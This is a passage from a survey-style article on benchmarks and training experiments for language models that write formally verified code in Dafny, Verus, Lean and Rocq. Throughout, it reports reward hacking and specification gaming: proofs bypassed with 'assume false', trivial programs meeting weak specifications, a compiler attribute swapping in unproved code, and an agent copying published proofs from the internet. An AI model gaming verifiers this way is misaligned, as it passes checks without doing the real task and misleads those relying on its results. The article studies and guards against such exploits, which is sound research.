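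The mix of tasks also affects the Lean success rate. A quarter of the Lean tasks use a new Lean feature for reasoning about step-by-step programs, and at least one model succeeded on only 7.6% of those. Without them, the rate would be about 33%.

Long solutions failed more often than short ones, but the length of the specification made little difference. On a subset of tasks, adding a description in ordinary language did not significantly improve results and, if anything, made them slightly worse. This makes sense when the verifier alone decides success, because the description adds nothing that the verifier checks.

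### The same 77 algorithms in each language

AlgoVeri (Zhao et al., February 2026) tests how much the language itself matters by using the same 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, with matching specifications written by experts. Gemini 3 Flash, with up to 15 rounds of repair, solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in both Verus and Lean. Dafny's lead therefore holds when the tasks are the same, at least for these models, but the order of Verus and Lean is less certain.

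However, matching specifications aren't equally convenient in every language. Zhao and colleagues avoided recursive definitions, for example, and accept that some of the resulting specifications look unnatural in Lean and make its proofs harder.

They also looked at where Gemini 3 Flash got stuck. In Dafny it fixed its syntax errors within a few rounds and spent the remaining rounds on the logic of the proof. In Verus it kept making syntax and type errors through all 15 rounds, so it often never reached the proof. In Lean it frequently cited lemmas that don't exist. Many of the failures in Verus and Lean reflect unfamiliarity with the language, which suggests that they could disappear fairly quickly as models improve.

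Error messages did not help every model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did about as well, and sometimes better, when it used the same amount of computing for fresh attempts instead of repairing old ones.

To count toward the scores above, a program also needed approval from the second language model, which judged whether it followed the description. Dafny accepted Gemini 3 Flash's solutions to 43 of the 77 tasks, and the judge approved 31 of those. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for such losses but do not separate them in the scores. Some solutions bypassed the proof, for instance by assuming a contradiction. Others contained real proofs, but of a simpler algorithm than the description asked for, such as union-find (a structure for tracking which items belong together) without its usual shortcut for speed. A filter like that of Bursuc and colleagues is designed to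 catch the bypasses but would have passed the simpler algorithms.

### Larger budgets

The original procedure allowed only five attempts. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean vericoding tasks, including BigNum and VERINA. Using the original procedure with reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, only slightly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in 2025.

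Yao then let the model reason before answering, keep the whole conversation instead of starting afresh each round, and search Mathlib for lemmas. Each search or submission counted toward a fixed limit on calls to the model.

| Calls allowed per task | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, all 423 tasks | 60.3% | 79.7% | 89.6% | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4, BigNum | 19.4% | 32.3% | 67.7% | 83.9% | 87.1% |
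| GPT-5.4-mini, BigNum | 12.9% | 12.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% | 17.7% |

The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, but it suggests that the Lean success rates of 2025 are a poor guide to what models can do. Running GPT-5.4 on all 423 tasks, with ten calls per task, cost about $65, or 15 cents per task.

The BigNum results are the most useful for deciding when to stop making calls. GPT-5.4 solved 20 of the 62 tasks in its first 20 calls and 22 more in the next ten. Yao suspects that the model committed early to a bad strategy and was slow to abandon it. GPT-5.4-mini had a similarly slow start but solved only three more tasks in its last 40 calls. Slow early progress is therefore a poor predictor of whether further calls will solve more tasks, and a sensible cap for one model may be far too low for another.

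Scores also depend on small details of the test script. The original script reads only the first code block in each response. When Yao reran the original procedure, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses contained several blocks, often a draft followed by a correction that the script did not read.

### CLEVER and VERINA

CLEVER and VERINA, both from 2025, are Lean benchmarks that also test specification writing. In CLEVER, a model writes a specification from a natural-language description and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. At release, the best systems completed all of these steps for one of the 161 problems, within a ten-minute limit.

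In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran newer agents on CLEVER. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 59 of the 161 problems. Flawed reference specifications explain much of the remaining gap. CLEVER's creators accepted after a review that 80 of the 161 are flawed (a later section covers such audits). Results were much better on vericoding alone, which means writing a program from the reference specification and proving that it meets it. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 72 of the 78 problems with a sound reference and no other defect.

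Sosso and colleagues also found four problems that other defects made infeasible. Solving two of these would require settling conjectures that were open at the time, one about the Collatz sequence and one about prime Fibonacci numbers. Both problems were included unintentionally and look like ordinary programming exercises. An agent told to continue until Lean accepts its proof could have worked on them indefinitely.

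VERINA has 189 tasks. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues gave models the formal specifications for these tasks, and the best model solved 15.3% of the tasks. Yao's agent with GPT-5.4 solved 96.3% in 2026.

The newest results are higher, but they count refutations as well as proofs. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), a system named EasyProver resolved all 189 VERINA tasks, all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean, and 113 of the 143 CLEVER tasks that would run on a current version of Lean. "Resolved" means that Lean's kernel accepted a proof of either the required statement or its negation. A refutation doesn't produce a working program. In 2025, the company Harmonic reported that its own system had resolved 183 VERINA tasks, proving 160 statements and refuting the other 23, which were false as written.

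Zhao and colleagues note that Harmonic found errors in about 10% of VERINA's specifications. Such an error can come to light when a model has to verify a fixed, correct program, because the program will violate the wrong specification and the proof will fail. A model that writes its own program may instead write one that meets the wrong specification, and the verifier will accept it. This could be one reason Yao's agent scored so high.

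### Correct programs that take too long

Programming competitions usually test a program by running it under time and memory limits. Breen and colleagues used this to compare proofs with tests. They translated 250 competition problems into Dafny and gave the model both the original description and a formal specification. AxDafny solved 56.4% of the problems, from 75% of the easy ones to 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% with a single attempt and no repair.

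They then converted the verified programs for the easy and medium problems to Python and ran the competition's own tests:

| | Verified by Dafny | Passed all tests | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium problems | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

Of the 127 verified programs, 89 failed, but none by giving a wrong answer. This is good evidence for both the proofs and the specifications, although a test can't establish whether a program that ran out of time would have given the right answer.

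Breen and colleagues give two causes for the failures. The specifications don't limit time or memory, so a model can use a slow method that is easier to prove correct. Dafny's sets and maps also run slowly after conversion to Python. The researchers don't report how many failures each cause explains. A user who needed these programs to run within the competition's limits would have had to reject most of them even though the verifier had accepted them.

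Agents sometimes met the specifications in VERINA and AlgoVeri with exponential-time programs, so Li and colleagues added to each task a plain-language instruction naming an algorithm or a running time. A solution had to follow the instruction as well as pass Lean. The best results were 77.2% on VERINA, with GPT-5.5, and 48.1% on AlgoVeri, with Claude Opus 4.7. Yao's agent scored 96.3% on VERINA without such an instruction, but the two experiments used different models and budgets, so the instruction may explain only part of the difference.

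Competition problems also show that the proof is usually harder than the program. *VeriContest*, from May 2026, has 946 such problems in Verus. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a working program from the description for 92% of them. When it was given a correct program and asked only for the proof, it succeeded on 14%. In that setting it could not switch to a program with an easier proof, as the fold example allowed.

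### Short tasks and published answers

These benchmarks are a good measure of how well a model can satisfy a short specification that somebody else has written. By 2026 the best models had nearly mastered this in Lean and were doing well in Dafny, at least where the tasks resemble programming exercises. Such tasks are very small. According to *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026), the median program is one line long for the 46 VERINA tasks that come with a reference proof, and eight lines long for 139 of the others. Bursuc and colleagues say that typical solutions to their tasks take fewer than 100 lines. A high score on such tasks doesn't show how a model will handle many modules that depend on one another, which the next section covers.

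The scores also don't measure whether the specification matches what was intended, since most of these tests treat the specification as correct. CLEVER and VERINA are partial exceptions because they compare the model's specification with a reference, but the reference may be wrong.

Most of DafnyBench comes from public GitHub files that include the annotations models have to restore, and Loughridge and colleagues warned that models might have seen them in training. An agent with internet access can also look up the answers. In early runs for *SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark of larger Verus projects, GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original code of two projects and copied its published proofs in 11 attempts.

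Benchmark scores are less reliable when models copy proofs from their training data. The copied proofs are still valid because, as *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* notes, the kernel checks every accepted proof. Copying is therefore a sensible way to produce a verified sorting function for a client. But the score is misleading when the client uses it to set a budget for a specification that nobody has met before. Sosso and colleagues withheld their agents' CLEVER solutions from the public release to keep them out of future training data. They instead published cryptographic fingerprints that anyone who obtains the solutions can use to check them.

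## Benchmarks on whole repositories

In a large program, a proof about one function may depend on facts about several others, and a change to one function can invalidate proofs elsewhere. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write and verify such programs. Its benchmark contains 43 Lean repositories, 13 translated from verification projects in Dafny, Verus or Rocq and 30 from Python libraries. Together they have 743 interfaces (signatures of functions to implement) and 2,705 specifications.

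### One program for every specification

The postconditions of `Largest` describe the output of a single function, whereas a specification in Vero often describes several functions at once. Ye and colleagues bundle all the functions of a repository into one object, `impl`, and write each specification as a predicate over it, meaning a statement that is true of some implementations and false of others. Here is a simplified version of their example, a ledger of bank accounts:

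```
def new_account_is_empty (impl : RepoImpl) : Prop :=
  ∀ id ledger, impl.hasAccount id ledger = false →
    impl.balance id (impl.openAccount id ledger) = some 0
```

If an account doesn't exist yet, opening it must give it a balance of zero. The program may store balances in any form, as long as the function that reads them is consistent with the function that opens accounts.

An agent completes a repository with specifications S₁ to Sₙ when Lean accepts proofs of

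S₁(impl) ∧ S₂(impl) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(impl)

for one and the same `impl`. It is not enough for each specification to hold of some implementation. One agent's program might satisfy S₁ and another's S₂, and putting their proofs together would verify neither program in full.

The main results give no credit for a partly verified repository. If a specification is unproved, the code may still contain the bugs that a proof would have ruled out, and easy specifications can inflate a partial score. If the agent also wrote the code, a missing proof may even mean that the code is wrong.

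Vero has two modes. In proof-only mode, the benchmark supplies a reference implementation as `impl`. In code-and-proof mode, the agent writes `impl` too, so the task is vericoding for a whole repository.

As in the tests on single functions, the grader copies only the agent's permitted blocks into a fresh copy of the repository and rejects proofs that rely on extra axioms. During development, these checks missed a proof bypass. In a repository about shortest paths, an agent defined the cost of a path as the minimum cost of any walk between the two points, if one exists. This makes the proof of optimality trivial, but Lean cannot run the definition. The agent therefore added an attribute that makes the compiler run a different function, an ordinary shortest-path algorithm. The compiler assumes that the two functions agree, so the proof did not cover the algorithm that ran, although its output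 matched the reference code on all 20,440 test graphs. Stronger specifications would not have prevented this, since an agent can define the function as whatever answer the specification describes. The grader now rejects the attribute.

### Results and budgets

Ye and colleagues tested two coding agents with four model configurations. Each had 90 minutes per repository and could edit files and run Lean.

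| Configuration | Repositories completed, code-and-proof | Repositories completed, proof-only | Specifications proved, code-and-proof | Cost per completed repository, code-and-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 | 87% | $106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 60% | $248 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 | 65% | $464 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 47% | $317 |

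The costs include failed attempts. They are rough because most runs hit the time limit before reporting their usage. On ten repositories, every configuration failed in both modes.

The strongest agent proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 63% of the repositories. If failures were independent, it would have completed far fewer. The average repository has 63 specifications, and the chance of proving all of them would be 0.87⁶³, or less than one in 5,000. The failures must therefore cluster, and the detailed results confirm it. In a repository about a piggy-bank smart contract, all four configurations proved the same 17 of 23 specifications in both modes. Those 17 each concern a single call to the contract, while the other six concern every state the contract can reach or a whole history of calls, so proving them requires an invariant that holds after each step.

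Completed repositories usually depend on a shared library of lemmas that the agent has to invent. In the median completed code-and-proof run, these helper lemmas made up 74% of the proof text. In the other runs, specifications that needed a chain of four or more helpers passed about 51% of the time, compared with 84% for those that needed none.

GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort completed 27 repositories, 25 of them within 45 minutes, which was half the time limit. Claude Opus 4.8 was still writing proofs when time ran out, so its score probably understates what it could do with longer. Across all configurations, 23% of the money went to the ten repositories that no configuration completed. This expense is hard to avoid, because those repositories can't be predicted from the specifications or the verifier.

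### Choosing an implementation that is easy to prove

The reference code in one Vero repository uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the lowest-cost way to assign workers to jobs. It takes 409 lines and tracks a complicated internal state. Three of the four configurations replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment and keeps the cheapest. This program was much easier to prove correct because it nearly restates the specification. All three configurations proved all 19 specifications. When required to use the reference code, all four proved only 12, and the seven they missed concerned optimality.

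The replacement is correct but too slow to use on large inputs, since 20 workers and 20 jobs already give more than two quintillion assignments to try. In a similar case, GPT-5.5 replaced binary search in a library of sorted containers with a scan through the whole list. It proved all 49 specifications, compared with 24 for the reference code. As with the competition problems, neither repository's specifications limit running time.

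The same freedom creates more ways to fail, because the agent must keep the whole repository compiling while it works. In a repository about Huffman coding, a data compression method, Claude Opus 4.8 left three functions unwritten, so the build failed and the model scored 0 of 127, although it had proved 116 in proof-only mode.

Ye and colleagues conclude that letting a model write the code as well as the proofs helps on easier repositories and hurts on harder ones. The counts for their strongest configuration fit this overall. On the 33 repositories it completed in at least one mode, it proved 74 more specifications when it could write the code itself. On the ten that no configuration completed, it proved 32 fewer. But that loss comes entirely from two repositories where it scored zero when writing both code and proofs. On the other eight, it did slightly better when it could write the code.

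For the weaker agents, speed seems to matter more. Claude Opus 4.8 proved a net 360 fewer specifications when it also had to write the code, and nearly all of those it left unproved were ones it had not attempted. It was slow to produce its first proofs, and writing the code left even less time for proving.

Agents also rarely reconsidered code they had written. In a repository about polynomial arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.8 needed to prove a lemma that one of its functions agreed with a reference function in the specifications. It attempted the proof in 16 scratch files, but the lemma would have been trivial if it had made its function identical to the reference one.

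### Proving that a specification is wrong

An agent that cannot finish a repository may be facing a mistake in the benchmark. Vero therefore has an audit route, which turns refutation, one of the three ways an attempt can end, into something the grader accepts. It allows three kinds of proof:

1. The reference code violates at least one specification: ¬(S₁(ref) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(ref)).
2. No implementation at all satisfies a particular specification: ¬∃ impl, S(impl).
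3. Each specification in a group is satisfiable, but no implementation satisfies the whole group.

The first applies in proof-only mode and the other two in code-and-proof mode. This is possible because the specifications are predicates, so an agent can state and prove something about every implementation at once.

A conflict in a repository for checking security certificates is an example of the third kind. One specification required the program to recognise the character "=" as padding. Another required it to reject every character whose code lies between those of "9" (57) and "A" (65). The code of "=" is 61, so no program could satisfy both. Manual review and type-checking had missed the mistake. GPT-5.5 found it and proved the conflict, and the core of the proof was one line of arithmetic.

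Three specifications for a key-value store were written to hold for any way of comparing keys. An agent refuted them with a comparison that gives the same answer for every pair, and the curators added the condition that comparisons must behave sensibly. In a library for bitmasks (rows of ones and zeros), specifications required that combining two masks preserve the length of the first, which does not happen when the second mask is shorter.

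The audits found 38 defective specifications in nine of the released repositories, plus six groups of conflicting specifications. Of the 38 defects, 18 came from mistranslated definitions, 17 from missing conditions, two from a mismatch with the reference code, and one from a direct conflict. The curators repaired all of them before the evaluation reported above. They had to judge each case by hand, because a refutation proves that something is wrong but does not show whether to change the code or the specification. A second auditing agent found that one of their draft repairs was wrong.

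The audit route finds specifications that demand too much but, like any search for refutations, misses weak ones. If someone replaced every specification in Vero with "true", no agent could prove any of the three statements. The exhaustive search for job assignments passes the audit for the same reason. A specification can also be wrong yet satisfiable. In proof-only mode, an agent can expose the mistake if the reference code behaves differently, but in code-and-proof mode it can go unnoticed, as may have happened in VERINA. If the person who translated a repository misunderstood it and based both the code and the specification on that misunderstanding, the two will match. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't establish that specifications are correct or complete, and they rely on human review for that.

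Lean's check on refutations matters because an agent can declare a property false to avoid a difficult proof. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for proving properties of distributed systems in which the proving agent may make such a claim. A second language model reviews the claim, with instructions to challenge it strongly. In one run the reviewer rejected the claim, and the prover went on to prove the theorem. This review catches some false claims, but the decision to stop depends on a model's judgement, whereas Vero requires a proof that the property is false.

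### One function at a time in real Rust systems

Other benchmarks take their tasks from large existing systems but provide the code and require only proofs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 tasks extracted from eight Rust systems verified with Verus, including operating systems and storage software. Each task requires a proof for one function, which is provided in a single file with everything it depends on. Verus assumes that the other functions meet their specifications. The average task has 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier Verus benchmarks.

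Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the tasks, taking an average of 15 minutes and $13.65 per task. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because the model also proved 93% of the tasks from Atmosphere, one of the operating systems, which was not yet public when the experiments began. Under Vero's rule of full coverage, however, Opus 4.5 would have completed only two of the eight systems, a replication library and a parser.

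In 460 of the tasks, the original human proof used helper lemmas, and the task file includes their statements. Removing these statements lowered Opus 4.5's success rate on these tasks only from 92% to 87%, but raised the average cost to $52. In the hardest project, a controller for Kubernetes, which manages clusters of computers, the success rate fell to 41% at $96 per task. Choosing good intermediate lemmas is therefore a large part of the work, as it was in Vero.

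These agents could stop working on a task before solving it. On the Kubernetes controller, o4-mini ran Verus fewer than three times per task on average and stopped within three minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran it almost 14 times. Opus 4.5 spent more than $500 on one task and still failed.

Sometimes the specification was at fault. In an unfinished file from Atmosphere, Sonnet 4.5 identified five lemmas whose statements needed changes, and human experts agreed on all five. One lemma stated that a list's first element no longer occurs in the list after it is removed. The model found the counterexample [1, 1] and added the condition that the list has no duplicates. Vero's audit looks for this kind of mistake, but here people confirmed it.

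A cheap model can make up some of the difference by attempting each task many times. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters proved 49% of the tasks from five of the systems, using 100 samples per task and rounds of debugging. Sonnet 4.5 proved 54% at about 50 times the cost.

### Lean and Rocq repositories

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 Lean repositories, covering subjects such as compilers and cryptographic protocols. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, proved 41.0% when the prompt contained just the relevant definitions and lemmas, and 34.8% when it also contained as much of the rest of the repository as would fit. Finding the right lemmas was only part of the difficulty, since the model failed to prove most of the theorems even when given them. The best predictor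 of failure was the length of the longest chain of definitions and lemmas behind a theorem.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 31.2% and 23.2% here, far below its 94% in Verus. The language, tasks and procedure all differ. Xin and colleagues took eight candidate proofs and allowed up to three repairs of each, whereas the agents in the Verus benchmark could keep working. Harmonic's Aristotle, a specialised prover, solved 69% of a separate set of 100 tasks. The files in that set included the statements of earlier lemmas, which made the tasks much easier. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65% on the same set with those statements and 41% without them.

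Progress in Rocq has been even faster. *Rango* (Thompson and Ferreira, 2024) introduced CoqStoq, a dataset of 196,929 theorems from 2,226 open-source projects, and a system that proved 32.0% of the theorems in the test set. *Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the existing proofs of the FSCQ file system as a test. General-purpose models of the time, such as GPT-4o, could produce only 38% of those proofs.

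*RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system described in *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) proved 69% of 200 theorems sampled from CoqStoq. *RAIN*'s own agent proved 91 of another 100 in a single run. An ordinary coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, did just as well, proving 96 of the same 100 within ten tries, at an average of about 62 cents per try on the theorems it could solve. However, 89 of those 100 theorems have human proofs of 30 steps or fewer, so the result is weaker evidence about long proofs.

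Before accepting a proof, Zhou and colleagues ran checks much like those of Lean's comparator.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports results on a much harder target, Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. An expert can take days to prove a single Iris lemma. Claude Opus 4.7, with up to 30 attempts per lemma, proved all 4,257 lemmas in the framework's four core modules. It also proved all 318 theorems in a CoqStoq library, of which earlier systems had proved about one in eight. However, the model may have seen the human proofs of Iris in training, and experts had already divided the work into lemmas, which agents in Vero must do themselves.

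Experiments in which agents write both code and proofs for a Rocq project are rarer. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), an agent wrote and verified the core of an interpreter for 47 processor instructions within 30 minutes. A matching attempt in Dafny did not finish in that time. Rocq showed the agent which proof goals remained, whereas Dafny's solver timeouts gave the agent little idea of what to fix. This is only one comparison, and Dafny does better on small tasks, but the result suggests that useful feedback matters more as projects grow.

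In the largest project, described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Claude Code agents helped verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, with 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The agents may change the specifications of individual functions as they work, so those specifications would be an unsafe completion criterion. The criterion is instead one theorem about the whole kernel, and its statement does not include them. If two parts of the kernel rely on conflicting specifications, the proof of this theorem fails. To learn what the project guarantees, a reader can therefore concentrate on the theorem and the definitions it uses, rather than the specification of every function.

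## Training experiments that reward a model for verified code

A loophole does more harm in training than in a benchmark. A benchmark tests a model whose weights stay fixed. The model may occasionally hit the loophole, which makes its score slightly too high. In training, each accepted answer makes similar answers more likely, so a loophole that the model hits once by accident can become its usual approach.

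The training algorithm in most such experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples several answers to the same task, gives each a reward r, and computes

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

It then makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose a verifier accepts only one of eight answers, for a reward of 1. The accepted answer gets an A of about 2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4. If the verifier accepts four of the eight, each accepted answer gets an A of only 1. Training therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, and it reinforces an answer that passes by a lucky trick as much as one with a genuine proof.

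Training also involves far more attempts than testing. A model that uses a trick once in a hundred attempts has about a 95% chance of not using it in a five-attempt test. The first training run described below called the verifier about 200,000 times.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) isolated this effect in a small simulation with deliberately faulty checkers. One checker marked a maths answer as correct if its first number was right, even when the final answer was wrong. A simple search that kept and varied high-scoring answers reached an average reward of 0.97, but a stricter checker accepted only 15% of those answers. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, the average reward matched the acceptance rate. The search used a fixed pool of answer templates and trained no language model, so the numbers don't carry over to real training. The results do show that an optimiser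 can exploit a fault from repeated rewards alone, without access to the checker's code.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The models from after this training scored well through unintended actions 32% to 170% more often than those from before it. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress to cheat. None of the test settings involved formal proofs.

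### A reward for verified Dafny

The most informative experiment on vericoding comes from Tan, whose MIT thesis dates from May 2026. Tan trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 618 programming problems in Dafny and kept 265 others for validation. Each task gave a description, a specification and an empty body to fill in. The model wrote eight programs per task, and each earned

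- 1 if it built, Dafny verified it and it passed a check for cheating,
- 0.1 if it built and passed the check but Dafny did not verify it,
- 0 otherwise.

The check compared the `requires` and `ensures` lines with the originals. It also rejected `assume false` and the attribute that turns off verification. This prevented the model from weakening the specification or using the most obvious proof bypasses.

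The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on the training tasks had kept rising, to 0.752, which suggests overfitting.

It would be easy to read 0.581 as a pass rate of 58.1%, but it includes partial credit. If v is the share of programs that verified and b the share that only built, then

v + 0.1b = 0.581.

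Since b can range from 0 to 1 − v, the pass rate is between 53.4% and 58.1%. The starting value of 0.022 could occur even if no programs were verified.

This is still a large improvement, so Tan looked at what the model was writing. In a task named Cowbell Packing, the specification had a single postcondition:

```
ensures result >= 0
```

The trained model's program was `result := 0`. It satisfies the specification and doesn't solve the problem.

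Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. The specification gave the formula for the answer in a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, and required the result to equal the helper's value. The model just called the helper. The tasks came from Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark, but its ghost-code safeguard did not cover this function.

The model had not edited the specification or assumed anything it should have proved in either case. Tan calls both answers "specification hacking". The cowbell program would be useless to anyone who needed the answer. The farm program would return the right area every time, and calling an existing function is normal good practice. It is a problem only in training, because the model earns full reward without having to work out an algorithm.

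The diagnosis is based on five validation tasks, the only ones for which the training run logged the model's answers at each checkpoint. On these tasks, the model's additions soon became very short and then hardly changed between checkpoints. Tan describes the analysis as diagnostic rather than exhaustive, and it doesn't show how much of the 0.581 came from weak specifications.

### Strict success and hack rate

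Tan distinguishes a raw pass, which means only that Dafny accepted the file, from a strict success:

strict success = raw pass, and specification preserved, and no forbidden constructs.

The specification counts as preserved if the signature, types, `requires` and `ensures` clauses, and any termination or framing annotations supplied with the task are unchanged. (Framing annotations state which memory a method may read or modify.) Forbidden constructs include `assume false`, other unjustified assumptions, and the attribute that disables verification. The hack rate is the share of raw passes that fail the stricter test:

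hack rate = P(not a strict success | raw pass).

A benchmark that lets models edit whole files should report these measures, but they cannot detect a weak specification because both definitions take the given specification as the standard. Both of Tan's examples count as strict successes, and a model could return 0 on every task with a postcondition like Cowbell Packing's and still have a hack rate of zero.

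### Fewer tasks and more attempts

Tan responded by changing the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark on how faithful the specification was to the description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from APPS, the collection used in the first run, passed the filter. Some of the rejected tasks were just too easy, so these counts don't show how many had weak specifications. No verifier can check the ratings, so the quality of the reward now depended partly on a language model's informal judgement.

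| Run | Model | Attempts per task | Measure on held-out tasks | Before | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 7B | 1 | Mean reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks | 7B | 1 | Mean reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Filtered tasks, with feedback | 30B | Up to 4 | Share verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

On the filtered tasks, the 7B model's reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Tan's explanation is that useful feedback had become scarce. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward, because each A is then zero. With a pass-or-fail reward, if each of K answers passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

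1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

For eight answers, this is 99% when p is 50%, but only 8% when p is 1%. Scarcity explains slow learning quite well, but it doesn't obviously explain why the reward fell after step 120. Overfitting is an unlikely cause of that drop because the training reward fell too.

A model whose programs always built but never verified would score 0.1, so the trained model, with a final score of 0.097, may have produced very few verified programs or none.

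For the last run, Tan switched to a model with 30 billion parameters and let it try each task up to four times. After a failure, the model received the original problem, its latest program and Dafny's error messages. Success on attempt t earned a reward of 0.75ᵗ⁻¹, so a program that verified on the third attempt earned about 0.56. Changing the specification or bypassing the proof now drew a penalty of 0.5 instead of a reward of zero. The share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

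The thesis's abstract describes an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the first figure is the 7B model's mean reward for one attempt, including partial credit, while the second is the share of tasks for which the 30B model produced verified code within four attempts. Tan acknowledges elsewhere in the thesis that too much changed between the runs to isolate the effect of feedback. The rise from 5.4% is the fairer measure of what training achieved.

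Most of that rise came from better first attempts, not from learning to repair programs. In 320 logged validation episodes, the model verified 87 programs on its first attempt and only three after a failure. In the training logs, 293 of the 558 episodes that began with a failure ended with empty or nearly empty programs. One of the rare successful repairs was on a task much like `Largest`, where the model's first invariant was too weak. On the fourth attempt it wrote an invariant equivalent to those in the proof of `Largest`, and Dafny accepted the program. Repair was far more useful to the much stronger model in AxDafny.

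### Models that write the specification

In all of Tan's runs, people or earlier models had fixed the specification in advance. In other experiments, the model also writes the specification. Verification alone is then a poor reward, because the model can write an empty specification such as `ensures true`. These experiments need another check to ensure that empty specifications earn no reward.

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024), an early system, used verified code to guide a model without changing its weights. Llama 3.1 70B translated Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus, and the verified translations became examples in the prompts for later rounds. A trick that passed the verifier could therefore spread through the examples much as it would through training.

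Three filters screened the pool. The simplest searched for known bypasses, such as `assume(false)`, and for trivial preconditions. In the second, a language model compared each translation with its Dafny source. In the third, a model tried to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array, and the system discarded the specification if Verus accepted the program. This third filter would have caught Cowbell Packing. It would probably also catch a Rust version of `Largest` without `m in s`, because returning the largest possible 32-bit integer satisfies the rest of the specification. But it can miss a weak specification that no trivial program meets, and it can reject a good one when the trivial program is correct.

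Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether the filters mattered by removing them and running the process on 100 programs. At first, one translation used `assume(false)`. After that translation entered the pool, the model used the statement more and more, until it appeared everywhere. When the statement was blocked, the model switched to trivial specifications and a debugging option that permits infinite loops. The experiment removed all three filters together, so it doesn't show which was most useful. With the filters in place, the system collected 247 translations and 579 examples of exploits. Given this collection as examples, Llama met 32.9% of a separate set of human-written specifications, compared with 11.8% without it, with up to 256 samples per task in both cases.

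Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained the weights of models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received a Dafny program and had to return it with a specification and the annotations needed for the proof. It earned one reward for valid syntax and another for passing the verifier. With only these two rewards, the 3B model passed the verifier more and more often, but its specifications got steadily worse because it learned to leave out any clause that was hard to prove.

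The researchers then added a "subset" reward, which the model earned only if its specification was at least as strong as a reference. Dafny had to prove two statements:

reference precondition ⇒ generated precondition,

reference precondition ⇒ (generated postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition).

These are the conditions for weakening given earlier, with the reference as the weaker specification. An empty specification fails them unless the reference is just as empty. `ensures true` fails the second condition because "true" doesn't imply any informative postcondition, and `requires false` fails the first because it excludes inputs that the reference allows.

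Adding this reward stopped the decline in quality, though slightly fewer programs were verified. On a benchmark of programs built from several functions, the 14B model wrote a specification at least as strong as the reference for 7.7% of the programs, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. These figures are low, but the untrained alternatives did worse.

The subset reward depends on the quality of the references, which Claude wrote and people only spot-checked. A model that matches a weak reference earns the full reward and has no further incentive to improve. An empty specification still earns the rewards for syntax and verification, but not the subset reward.

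### Rewarding a specification for what it rejects

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with a set of wrong answers. They ran the program on an input and had a language model change the output to something plausible but wrong. A good specification should reject the input paired with the changed output.

Their running example is a program that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty:

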